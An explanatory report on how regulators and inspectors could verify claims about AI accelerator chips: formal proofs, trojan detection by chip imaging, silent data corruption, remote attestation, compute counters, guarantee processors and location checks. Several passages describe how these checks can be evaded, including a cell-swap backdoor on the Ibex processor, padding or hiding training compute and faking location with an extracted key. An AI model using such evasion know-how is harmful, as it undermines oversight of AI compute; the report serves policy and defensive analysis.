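Disturbed memory cells need a different kind of evidence. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in tightly packed cells, and accessing one row very frequently can change bits in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto caused these bit changes in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, and showed that the changes could ruin the accuracy of image-recognition models. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. Islam and colleagues describe earlier work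 in which a damaged model still seemed to function but misclassified inputs that the attacker had chosen. They call that work preliminary because it examined the models but not the accelerators they run on.

An ordinary ISA already forbids a program's data from changing unless an instruction changes it, so a regulator doesn't need a new clause to call it a fault when repeated accesses to one memory row flip bits in neighbouring rows. But a proof about the processor's RTL can't rule this fault out, because RTL doesn't describe the charge in memory cells. The memory's maker could instead declare how many accesses a row can withstand before bits in its neighbours flip, and a laboratory could test samples against that figure.

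Without a contract, an operator can still limit leakage by restricting what the inspector measures. A meter for a whole facility can detect large training runs from two readings per second. If each reading distinguishes about 1,000 power levels, it carries at most 10 bits, so the meter receives no more than 20 bits per second. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, which would take over 2,500 years to leak at that rate. This limit holds whatever the chips do, even if a program is trying to send the weights out. It doesn't protect short secrets, though, because a 256-bit encryption key could leak in 13 seconds.

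## How can anyone tell that a physical chip does what its specification says and nothing more?

The proofs of leakage contracts apply to a processor's RTL, but an inspector has a finished chip. Software converts the RTL into a gate-level netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections. Engineers arrange the gates into a layout, a foundry makes chips from the layout, and each chip loads firmware when it starts. A mistake or deliberate change at any of these steps can make the chip differ from its specification, so each step needs its own check.

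| Step | Check | Who can do it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to RTL | Formal proof, or test programs in simulation | The maker; anyone, if the RTL is open | The specification is right, and the proof or tests reach the faulty case |
| RTL to netlist | Equivalence checking | The maker | The checking software works |
| Netlist to layout | Layout-versus-schematic comparison | The maker and its contractors | The foundry describes its standard circuits accurately |
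| Layout to chip | Electron-microscope images, which destroy the chip | Anyone with the layout, some chips and the equipment | The other chips are the same, and different circuits look different |
| Chip to working chip | Test programs on every chip | The owner | The tests trigger any fault, and no new fault develops later |
| Chip to loaded firmware | Remote attestation | Anyone who can send the chip a request | The chip's key is secret, and its maker is honest |

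Makers of commercial AI accelerators keep the RTL, netlist and layout secret, so an outsider can usually do only the last two checks.

### Proving that the design follows the manual

Arm, whose processor designs go into most smartphones, has a published method for checking its RTL against its own manuals. Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, describe four steps:

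1. Start with a model of the processor in which no instruction is under way.
2. Let a program called a model checker consider every sequence of instructions up to a certain length, so that the processor can get into complicated internal states.
3. Read the registers just before and just after the last instruction.
4. Compare the change with the one the manual requires.

For an instruction that adds two registers, the requirement in step 4 is one line of code, which checks that the destination register holds the sum. That line can catch subtle faults because the model checker tries the addition after many different instruction sequences. In one unreleased processor, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest program that showed the fault had five instructions, which had to line up correctly with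 the processor's two pipelines. The model checker found the fault in about two minutes. Conventional tests typically find such faults only near the end of development.

The manual for Arm's larger processors has over 2,500 pages and 1,280 instruction encodings, so writing every requirement by hand was impractical. Arm instead converted the manual into a program and ran billions of test instructions on it before relying on it. *Verifying against the official ARM specification* (Reid, 2016) reports that the checks that followed found bugs in both the specification and the processors. Reineke notes that Arm later released a machine-readable version of the manual, whereas Intel and AMD have not adopted any of the formal versions of their manuals that academics wrote.

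Arm used the method on eight processors and found bugs in all of them. But the model checker covers only sequences up to a fixed length, so it can miss a fault that appears only in a longer sequence. Ruling out faults in sequences of any length would require further proofs about the processor's internal state, like those LeaVe constructs for small processors.

The method also leaves out floating-point arithmetic, which is most of what an AI accelerator does. Arm checked floating-point instructions with only a few values, such as 0, 1 and infinity. This shows whether the right numbers reach the arithmetic unit, but not whether the unit calculates correctly. Arm checks the unit by other methods, and Reid and colleagues cite formal proofs at Intel that cover such units, including those in its graphics processors. A maker of AI chips could presumably combine proofs like Intel's with this method.

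Outsiders can do this work for open designs. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* describes a proof kit from Axiomise that found bugs in processor cores their designers had already verified and sent for manufacture. Axiomise has an interest in such results because it sells the kit, but Huang and colleagues had no such interest when they found their bug in Rocket. For accelerators, the proofs described earlier cover only one small machine-learning design and parts of Gemmini, and nobody seems to have published a comparable proof for a complete commercial tensor core.

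### From the RTL to the layout

An equivalence checker proves that the netlist computes the same results as the RTL. It pairs the registers in the two descriptions and compares only the logic between them, so it can check a large chip in small pieces. A layout-versus-schematic comparison then reconstructs the circuit from the shapes in the layout and checks that it matches the netlist. Makers routinely run both before manufacture, because fixing a mistake afterwards can require new masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers. A set of masks for an advanced process costs millions of dollars.

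An independent laboratory could repeat both comparisons if the maker gave it the files, preferably using software from another supplier. However, both comparisons check only that the layout matches the RTL. If an employee hid a backdoor in the RTL, or a component licensed from another company contained one, the later steps would copy it into the layout and the comparisons would pass.

### Comparing the chip with the layout

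Most chip designers send their layouts to an outside foundry. Someone who works there or intercepts the layout could change it before the chip is made. To look for such changes, an inspector can grind or etch a chip down to its transistors, photograph it with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the original layout.

Puschner and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They imaged four chips made with different manufacturing processes. Instead of manufacturing altered chips, one team changed the layout files, and a second team looked for mismatches between the files and the images. The study reports that the second team found 37 of the 40 changes.

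The breakdown in Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, is consistent with that total. It covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate, that designers use many times on one chip. The second team missed three of these changes, all on the chip made with the 28-nanometre process, the smallest in the study. Dorschel and colleagues then tried a method of their own on the same images:

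| Process | Replaced cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replaced cells found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. It found every replaced cell. Dorschel and colleagues write that it also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but by their own figures it did so on only two.

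The perfect score is only limited reassurance, because Puschner's team chose the replacements at random, and an attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical via patterns in the 28-nanometre library, one each at 90 and 40 nanometres, and none at 65. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs for the same input, as with an inverter, which flips its input, and a buffer, which leaves it unchanged.

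They used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, one of the RISC-V processors in the leakage-contract proofs. Replacing two cells in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privilege, so any program could read the others' passwords and keys. They did not manufacture the altered processor, but its cells would look correct in images like those in the study. The proofs about Ibex's RTL would still be true, but they would not apply to this chip.

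An ordinary test could catch this backdoor, because a program that tried to read protected memory would succeed when it should fail. A backdoor that waited for a secret trigger would be harder to catch but would need more replaced cells. Designers can also protect themselves by avoiding cells that look alike, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on area or speed.

Current AI chips use processes several generations newer than 28 nanometres. The lookalike pairs suggest that imaging gets harder as circuits shrink, but this evidence comes from a single 28-nanometre library, and the three larger processes had nearly the same average similarity between cells. The number of transistors is a more certain obstacle. An H100 has 80 billion, and an inspector would need sharp images of all of them.

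Imaging a few chips also doesn't show that the rest of the batch is unaltered, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out. If a foundry altered one chip in a thousand, an inspector would have to destroy about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. The foundry would probably need a second set of masks to alter only some of the chips, since all chips printed from one set share a layout. X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, but the methods with enough resolution currently need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

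Another approach is to compare each chip's power draw or timing with that of a chip known to be good. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) states that this typically cannot detect changes more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip. If that held for an H100, the smallest detectable change would involve around eight million transistors, far more than the handful in two replaced cells.

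Designers can make a chip harder to tamper with by packing the layout so tightly that an attacker has no room for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams defended layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the best-defended layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Testing every chip, and the faults that tests miss

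Testing doesn't destroy the chip, so an owner can test every chip, but only on a sample of inputs. Even a simple instruction that combines two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible input pairs. A thousand machines, each trying a billion pairs per second, would take about seven months to test them all, and that would cover only one instruction in one situation.

The fault Arm found needed a particular sequence of five instructions. With 1,280 encodings, there are about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> such sequences. If each instruction also uses three of 31 registers, the number rises to about 10<sup>38</sup>, not counting the possible values in the registers. Test writers therefore concentrate on cases where they expect mistakes, such as the largest and smallest numbers, and fill in the rest at random.

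A chip can also be faulty even when its design is correct. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. These cores returned wrong answers without any error message. One encrypted data incorrectly and made the matching mistake when decrypting it, so the data seemed fine until another machine tried to read it.

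Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it also happens on AI chips. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta, which had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs. Silent data corruption on GPUs caused about 1.4% of these failures, or about one every eight days. Google reported a case of silent data corruption every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters.

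Zheng and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, studied 23 faulty GPUs from the company's training clusters. The usual stress tests, such as multiplying large matrices repeatedly, missed more than 60% of faulty devices. The faults depended on the data and on which part of the chip was in use. The units for complicated mathematical functions failed more often than the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, so a test that only multiplies matrices would miss many faults. When ByteDance repeated the jobs that had exposed the faults, the worst GPU gave a wrong result every time, while the rarest fault appeared about once in 100 million repetitions.

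The errors looked like software bugs, so engineers could spend days or weeks looking for a mistake in the code. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model, and in six of them the error measure that training is supposed to reduce suddenly jumped, at different points.

Only a quarter of the faults appeared during burn-in, the stress testing before a chip enters service. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% appeared after about a year. These percentages come from a small number of GPUs, but they suggest that testing before delivery can't replace later checks. The laboratory tests that US rules require before an H200 goes to China, for example, would miss any fault that develops in the data centre.

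Error-correcting memory doesn't help much, because the faults are in the circuits that calculate. It is also designed mainly for single flipped bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the gates of a production-class GPU for over three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors. Others changed several bits, turned a number into zero or infinity, or produced a value that is not a number. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) argues that permanent faults of this kind are becoming more common as transistors shrink and chips grow more complex.

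ByteDance now looks for faulty GPUs by re-execution. Two groups of GPUs process the same data, and software compares short fingerprints of their results at several points. If the fingerprints differ, engineers replace the suspect group, restart training, and look for the faulty chip later. Zheng and colleagues report that the system had handled 40 incidents.

This works only if two healthy groups produce identical results, so ByteDance fixed the random seeds, the order of communication and the GPU routines. Doing so changed the time per training step by no more than 0.01%. This is encouraging for auditors, since Badash and colleagues had warned that making results repeatable often slows the work considerably. But it is one company's measurement of its own software, and both groups use that company's GPUs.

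An auditor who finds a mismatch must also consider that the operator's chip, or the auditor's own, may be faulty. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud company had removed from service and compared them with models trained on healthy machines. The errors were usually small, but some models ended up with different weights. Repeating the disputed step on several chips would show which result was wrong, but not whether the operator had known about the fault.

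### What remote attestation proves

The last check in the chain concerns firmware, which the owner or the maker can replace after every other check is complete. An inspector can't simply ask the operator which version is running, because the operator might lie. With remote attestation, the chip itself signs the answer. The details vary between makers, but for a chip like the H100 the process is roughly this:

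1. In the factory, the chip receives a secret key that software can't read. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, a small piece of built-in code that nobody can change calculates a hash of the firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. Each piece of firmware can then measure the next in the same way.
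3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the random number, the hashes and some security settings. Including the random number prevents the operator from sending an old report.
5. The inspector checks the signature and the certificate, and asks the maker whether it has withdrawn the certificate.
6. The inspector compares the hashes with reference values that the maker has published for approved firmware.

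Hardware may be wrong even if everything in its attestation report matches. If someone added an attestation circuit to the altered Ibex processor, its report would match, because the two replaced cells would affect neither the key nor the firmware. A GPU that had developed a silent fault would usually pass too.

Matching hashes show that the chip loaded the firmware file its maker approved, but not what the firmware does. To learn that, an inspector needs the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same file from it. Islam and colleagues note that Intel also offers an attestation service for the H100. Customers can therefore have a second company check the reports, but NVIDIA still issues the chips' certificates and the reference values.

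Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some attestation schemes, which matters when the operator under inspection owns the building.

### The problem of "nothing more"

An inspector can test the instructions in a chip's manual by running them, but can't do the same for functions they don't know about. A chip can have such functions and still conform to its specification, for example if it secretly keeps a copy of an encryption key in a buffer that software can't see.

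Undocumented instructions are common enough that researchers have built tools to find them. In 2017, the security researcher Christopher Domas released Sandsifter, which runs huge numbers of byte patterns on Intel-compatible processors and records which ones the processor accepts. It found instructions missing from several makers' manuals. These weren't necessarily malicious, because makers also leave instructions undocumented for their own testing or because they plan to remove them.

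Another way to find problems is to run the same programs on chips from different makers and compare the results. Thomas and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, did this with RISC-V processors in *RISCVuzz* (2024). They found that the T-Head C910 had faulty vector instructions for storing rows of numbers. The flaw, which they named GhostWrite, let any program overwrite any other program's data because the instructions wrote directly to physical memory, bypassing the boundaries between programs. Owners could prevent attacks only by switching off all of the processor's vector instructions.

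Both methods would be harder to use on an AI accelerator. NVIDIA's machine instructions have been 128 bits long since the Volta generation, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible patterns. Most of the bits only name registers or constants, so a search could skip most patterns, but a hidden instruction might require one exact value in those bits. Comparing chips from different makers isn't possible, because only NVIDIA makes chips that run SASS. A tester could compare two NVIDIA chips, but they would share any backdoor the company had designed.

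The instruction set may also cover only part of the chip. NVIDIA said in 2024 that its GPUs contain 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors, which run firmware to manage the rest of the chip. The PTX manual doesn't describe these processors, so an inspector could test every PTX instruction without learning what the processors do.

An update can make an accurate manual wrong. Many processors carry out complicated instructions with microcode, a list of simpler internal steps that the maker can replace. In 2025, Google researchers showed that a weakness in the signature check on several generations of AMD processors let them load their own microcode. As a demonstration, they made the instruction that returns a random number always return 4. The manual was still correct for unmodified processors, and AMD released a fix. A certificate of conformance therefore needs to name the microcode and firmware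 versions as well as the chip.

A stricter specification would make hidden instructions easier to detect. If RISC-V required a chip to stop the program at every undefined bit pattern, a hidden instruction would violate the specification, and a complete proof about the RTL would expose it. But the maker would have to do the proof or let someone else see the RTL. Without that access, inspectors have to rely largely on penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the chip. According to Islam and colleagues, its success depends heavily on the testers' expertise, especially against attacks nobody has seen before.

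### What could have settled the dispute over the H20?

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It asked the company to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and to supply evidence. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors and that no one can access or control them remotely. NVIDIA later developed optional software to estimate a chip's location. TRT World reports that the regulator questioned whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that NVIDIA firmly denied that they could.

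The two sides needed different evidence. China could have proved its suspicion with one demonstration, for example by sending an H20 a message that shut it down. Failing to find such a message would not have proved NVIDIA right, because the inspectors might not have known which message to send.

To support its denial, NVIDIA could have let inspectors whom both sides trusted examine the RTL and the firmware's source code. The inspectors would have had to trace the RTL through the netlist and layout, then image H20s that China had picked at random from its purchases and compare them with the layout. They would also have had to rebuild the firmware from source and check that it matched the files on the chips. The inspection would have exposed many of NVIDIA's most valuable trade secrets to people advising a foreign government, and the imaging would have gone far beyond anything in the published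 studies. Attestation could have confirmed which firmware the chips had loaded, but only to a regulator that trusted NVIDIA's keys.

An inspection in 2025 also couldn't have ruled out a backdoor in later firmware. If only NVIDIA can sign firmware for its GPUs, a Chinese owner has to either trust each update or refuse updates, including those that fix security flaws. Inspectors could review every update before the owner installs it, but they would need the source code each time.

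A Chinese data centre could have reduced the risk more cheaply by keeping its H20s off the internet. A remote command can't reach an isolated chip, and a chip that needed regular permission to keep working would soon stop, which would expose the mechanism. The owner could also have recorded all traffic to and from the servers. Isolation wouldn't stop a timer inside the chip or a trigger hidden in ordinary data, and it would be impractical for a service that has to answer customers online. But it would have removed much of the danger for a company training a model on its own data, without requiring NVIDIA to reveal anything.

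## Which claims about AI computing could regulators verify with specifications?

Specifications help regulators most with claims about what a chip computed. They help little with suspicions of hidden functions, like China's about the H20, because a maker that wanted to hide a function would leave it out of the manual. They hardly matter for verifying a chip's location, although that is the claim US lawmakers are closest to making companies prove.

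### Speed, results, leaks and hidden functions

Regulators can't calculate a chip's speed from the ISA alone. The ISA defines how many multiply-and-adds a matrix instruction performs and in which number format, and a TPP calculation needs both. But the maker has to supply the number of arithmetic units and the top clock speed.

Verifying a claim about what a chip computed depends much more on the specification, since an exact one would let an auditor compare a rerun with the original results bit by bit. The auditor also needs the program, its inputs and the order of additions. Researchers have built accurate models of the arithmetic, and ByteDance has made real training repeatable, but nobody seems to have combined the two to audit an operator who was trying to cheat.

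An ordinary instruction set architecture (ISA) provides no evidence that a chip keeps secrets. A leakage contract, which specifies what information a chip may leak through side channels, could provide that evidence, but no one has proved that an AI accelerator satisfies one. For now, an operator's best protection is to limit what the inspector's instruments can record.

To check the claim that a chip has no hidden functions, inspectors could compare its design with the functions listed in the specification. They would need the chip's design files and firmware source code, which no maker of a leading AI chip seems to have given to outsiders.

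### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU relies on figures that developers report themselves and has no independent technical way to check them.

An ISA makes it possible to define what a counter should count. One common PTX matrix instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 matrix and adds the product to another matrix. That takes 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 multiply-and-adds, or 4,096 operations, so a training run at the EU threshold needs

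$$\frac{10^{25}}{4{,}096} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{21}\ \text{such instructions.}$$

An H100 that reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak does about 396 trillion operations per second. At that rate the run takes about 7 million H100-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 H100s.

If every chip counted its matrix instructions and signed the total with a secret key, the counter would have to weight each instruction by its size. The largest 16-bit matrix instruction on Hopper performs 524,288 operations, 128 times as many as the 4,096-operation instruction above. A specification would also have to state what happens when the counter is full. At an H100's peak speed, a 64-bit counter of single operations would overflow after about five hours, while one that counted in units of 4,096 operations would last more than two years.

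No published ISA seems to define such a signed counter. RISC-V has a register that counts completed instructions, but it would count a matrix multiplication instruction the same as an ordinary addition, and the chip doesn't sign the total. PTX has performance-monitoring registers, but the manual leaves their behaviour undefined.

The hardware can already measure more than the manuals describe. According to a report from RAND, a US research organisation, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s contain counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic. NVIDIA built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so the paper's taxonomy rates them as the weakest metering design against a determined cheat. James Petrie has proposed a more robust design that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block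 disables an essential circuit when its allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Even a perfectly honest counter would leave a regulator with several problems:

- Training and inference use the same matrix instructions. A company that spent 29 days answering questions on 10,000 H100s could report the same total as one that trained a model.
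- Some operations add nothing to the model. Training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory, which can raise the count by about a third, and an operator could also multiply zeros all day to make a chip look busy.
- The total covers only chips that have the counter and report it. An operator could move part of the run to unregistered chips. If the counter covered only matrix instructions, the operator could also use the H100's ordinary arithmetic units, which are several times slower.
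- A model can benefit from computation done earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning an existing model, training a small model to imitate a larger one, and enlarging a model after its first training run.

A regulator can calculate an upper limit on a company's computation without any counter. An H100 running at its full 8-bit peak would need 1.4 million hours to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company that had fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours available, and no other chips, can't have crossed the threshold. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, so this evidence exists for rented chips. For chips that a company owns, the regulator needs a registry and someone to check that it is complete.

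### A second processor to watch the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would do more than count. Petrie and colleagues described the idea in a 2024 memo and developed it in several 2025 reports. They propose putting a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and routing the chip's instructions and data through it.

The guarantee processor could just monitor the chip, adding up the operations that went into each model without counting any twice, recording hashes of the training data, and signing the result. This record could support a claim that the chip did no undeclared training, provided the declared work accounts for everything the chip did. The processor could also stop the chip when a licence expired. In one version, a licence would need the approval of a majority of a chosen group of governments.

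To do any of this, the guarantee processor must be able to interpret the accelerator's interface. Suppose it must stop a training run at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It can inspect a compiled program on its way into the GPU, but the GPU then runs that program from its own memory, where a loop may execute one matrix instruction once or a billion times. The guarantee processor therefore needs either a trustworthy counter inside the GPU or enough information about the program to calculate the count. To calculate it, the processor would have to decode SASS, which NVIDIA barely documents. An outside company could hardly add such a processor without help from NVIDIA, which could share the details confidentially or build a simpler interface for the purpose.

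Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security. They estimate that strong physical protection could take several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that no one has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down, and that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

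NVIDIA opposes the gating function. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. This objection is weaker against a processor that can only monitor, although hackers might still use it to steal the data it can access. Foreign buyers have a separate reason to object to a gate, since whoever controls the licences could shut down their data centres.

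### Checking the work without trusting the chip

Other researchers would rather not rely on the accelerator at all. Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 that inspectors attach their own monitoring devices to AI hardware, including taps on its network cables. Combined with re-execution, such a system could work like this:

1. Inspectors install a tap on the network cables of each server. The tap copies the traffic during short periods that the operator can't predict.
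2. The operator declares which programs ran, and keeps the inputs and saved copies of the model.
3. The inspectors choose some of the recorded periods and ask for the matching files.
4. They rerun that work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results with the recorded traffic.

A false declaration would produce a mismatch even if the accelerator were faulty or its maker dishonest, so the two sides have to trust only the taps and the separate cluster. If the cluster uses the same GPU model as the operator, the inspectors don't need a full description of its arithmetic, because the hardware itself produces the correct result. They need an exact specification if they distrust that GPU and want to use different hardware.

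Sampling keeps the amount of data manageable. A 400-gigabit network link, typical for one H100 in a large cluster, can carry over 4 petabytes a day. Recording a thousandth of that takes about 4 terabytes of storage. Rerunning a thousandth of the work of 10,000 GPUs takes about ten GPUs, if the software lets a few chips add numbers in the same order as the many chips that did the original work. If 5% of the recorded periods contained undeclared work, 60 random samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

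The taps miss data that the eight GPUs in a typical server exchange over internal links, so an operator could train a small model without sending much over the network. Training methods that need little communication would make larger hidden runs possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Inspectors would also need a power meter and a way to compare the time and energy used with what the declared work should have taken. The operator would want the recordings to stay in the building, since they may contain model weights and customers' data.

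Network taps are ordinary equipment and re-execution works in practice, so this design needs less new technology than FlexHEG. But nobody seems to have published a test of the whole system on a large cluster.

### Two ways to rate feasibility

The two taxonomies published in 2026 ask different questions about such tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how ready each of 20 mechanisms is, based on a review of the literature:

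| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Site inspections, cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | Software location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research and development | Operation counters, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Approval of training runs by several parties' cryptographic keys, limits on links between chips |

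The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are in the lower half of the table. The taxonomy cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had begun in April 2026, when the taxonomy appeared, enough chips would be in use by late 2031 at the earliest.

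Some of its ratings may be out of date. It states that no published study measures how often power monitoring wrongly detects training, but several of the 2026 experiments on power traces report false-alarm rates.

Koopmanschap and Barten seem more optimistic about chips that inspectors can reach. They ask how small a facility can get before a method stops working, and conclude that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should remain possible at small sizes. Finding hidden facilities is the first method to fail, because satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones.

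The two assessments are compatible, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't assume that advanced chip features will work. Their system relies on inspectors inside the data centre, who can cut the power if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Seven of the eight proposals in their comparison include on-site inspectors, four include off-chip measurements, and three include rerunning declared workloads. Better evidence from the chips would let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors and fewer shutdowns, which should make an agreement easier to accept. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not whether any government would let foreign inspectors switch off its data centres.

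### Where a chip is

Checking a chip's location takes a secret key and a clock. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

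$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out China but not Indonesia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Passing the message through a computer in Malaysia would only delay the reply further.

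A late reply proves little, since the network may have been busy. The time the chip takes to sign also loosens the distance limit, by 1,500 kilometres for a signature that takes 10 milliseconds. If the maker could prove that signing never takes less than, for example, 9 milliseconds, the server could subtract that time and get a tighter limit. The ISA contributes almost nothing to this check, because the server and chip must use the same message format but the result doesn't depend on how the chip multiplies matrices.

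The method fails if someone extracts the key, because a small computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. It also can't show who is using a chip over the internet. But it is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

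### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting AI chips to China. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported chips. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips.

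In the same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips. He said they had never put this in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

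The objection is reasonable for a system that must track millions of chips despite determined smugglers, and nobody has tried such a system. But the bill doesn't require makers to use signal delays. According to Infobae, they could also comply through site inspections or sworn statements, neither of which needs new technology. Sworn statements would be the weakest evidence, since a smuggler can lie.

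The bill is now close to becoming law. By 11 November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

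Before Congress acted, NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to show US export officials which chips they have and where. It already covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

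Fleet Intelligence depends on a program that runs on the customer's own servers and sends readings to NVIDIA. The program's source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. The software can also check a GPU by remote attestation, but NVIDIA supports this only on Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin generation, not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. For Hopper chips, an inspector has to rely more on unsigned readings from a server that the suspected smuggler may control.

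NVIDIA has not explained how the software will determine a GPU's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses signal delays, but NVIDIA's technical description doesn't mention them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave neither a start date nor an exact method. Until NVIDIA discloses the method, outsiders can't judge how hard the check would be to fool.

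### Should makers have to publish their specifications?

A regulator could require chip makers to publish a complete, machine-readable specification before they sell an AI accelerator. The main argument for this is that outsiders could then check results without the maker's permission. Researchers now have to work out the arithmetic of every new GPU generation by experiment, although the maker's engineers already know it. The engineers could describe it in a few pages, or release a program that computes the exact result of each matrix instruction.

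A machine-readable version would also remove arguments about what the text means, and auditors could generate tests from it. Arm has already released a machine-readable manual for its processors, and AMD publishes files that list its GPUs' instructions and encodings. Petrie and colleagues similarly recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, which does the checking, so that the public can audit it.

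Chip makers have good reasons to resist publishing detailed specifications. A full description of SASS would help rivals build chips that run software written for NVIDIA's GPUs, much as Amdahl Corporation sold computers that ran IBM's programs. It could also help Chinese chip designers, which would undermine the export controls that the specification was meant to support. NVIDIA changes SASS between generations, and would be less free to do so if auditors' tools and regulators' approvals depended on the published version.

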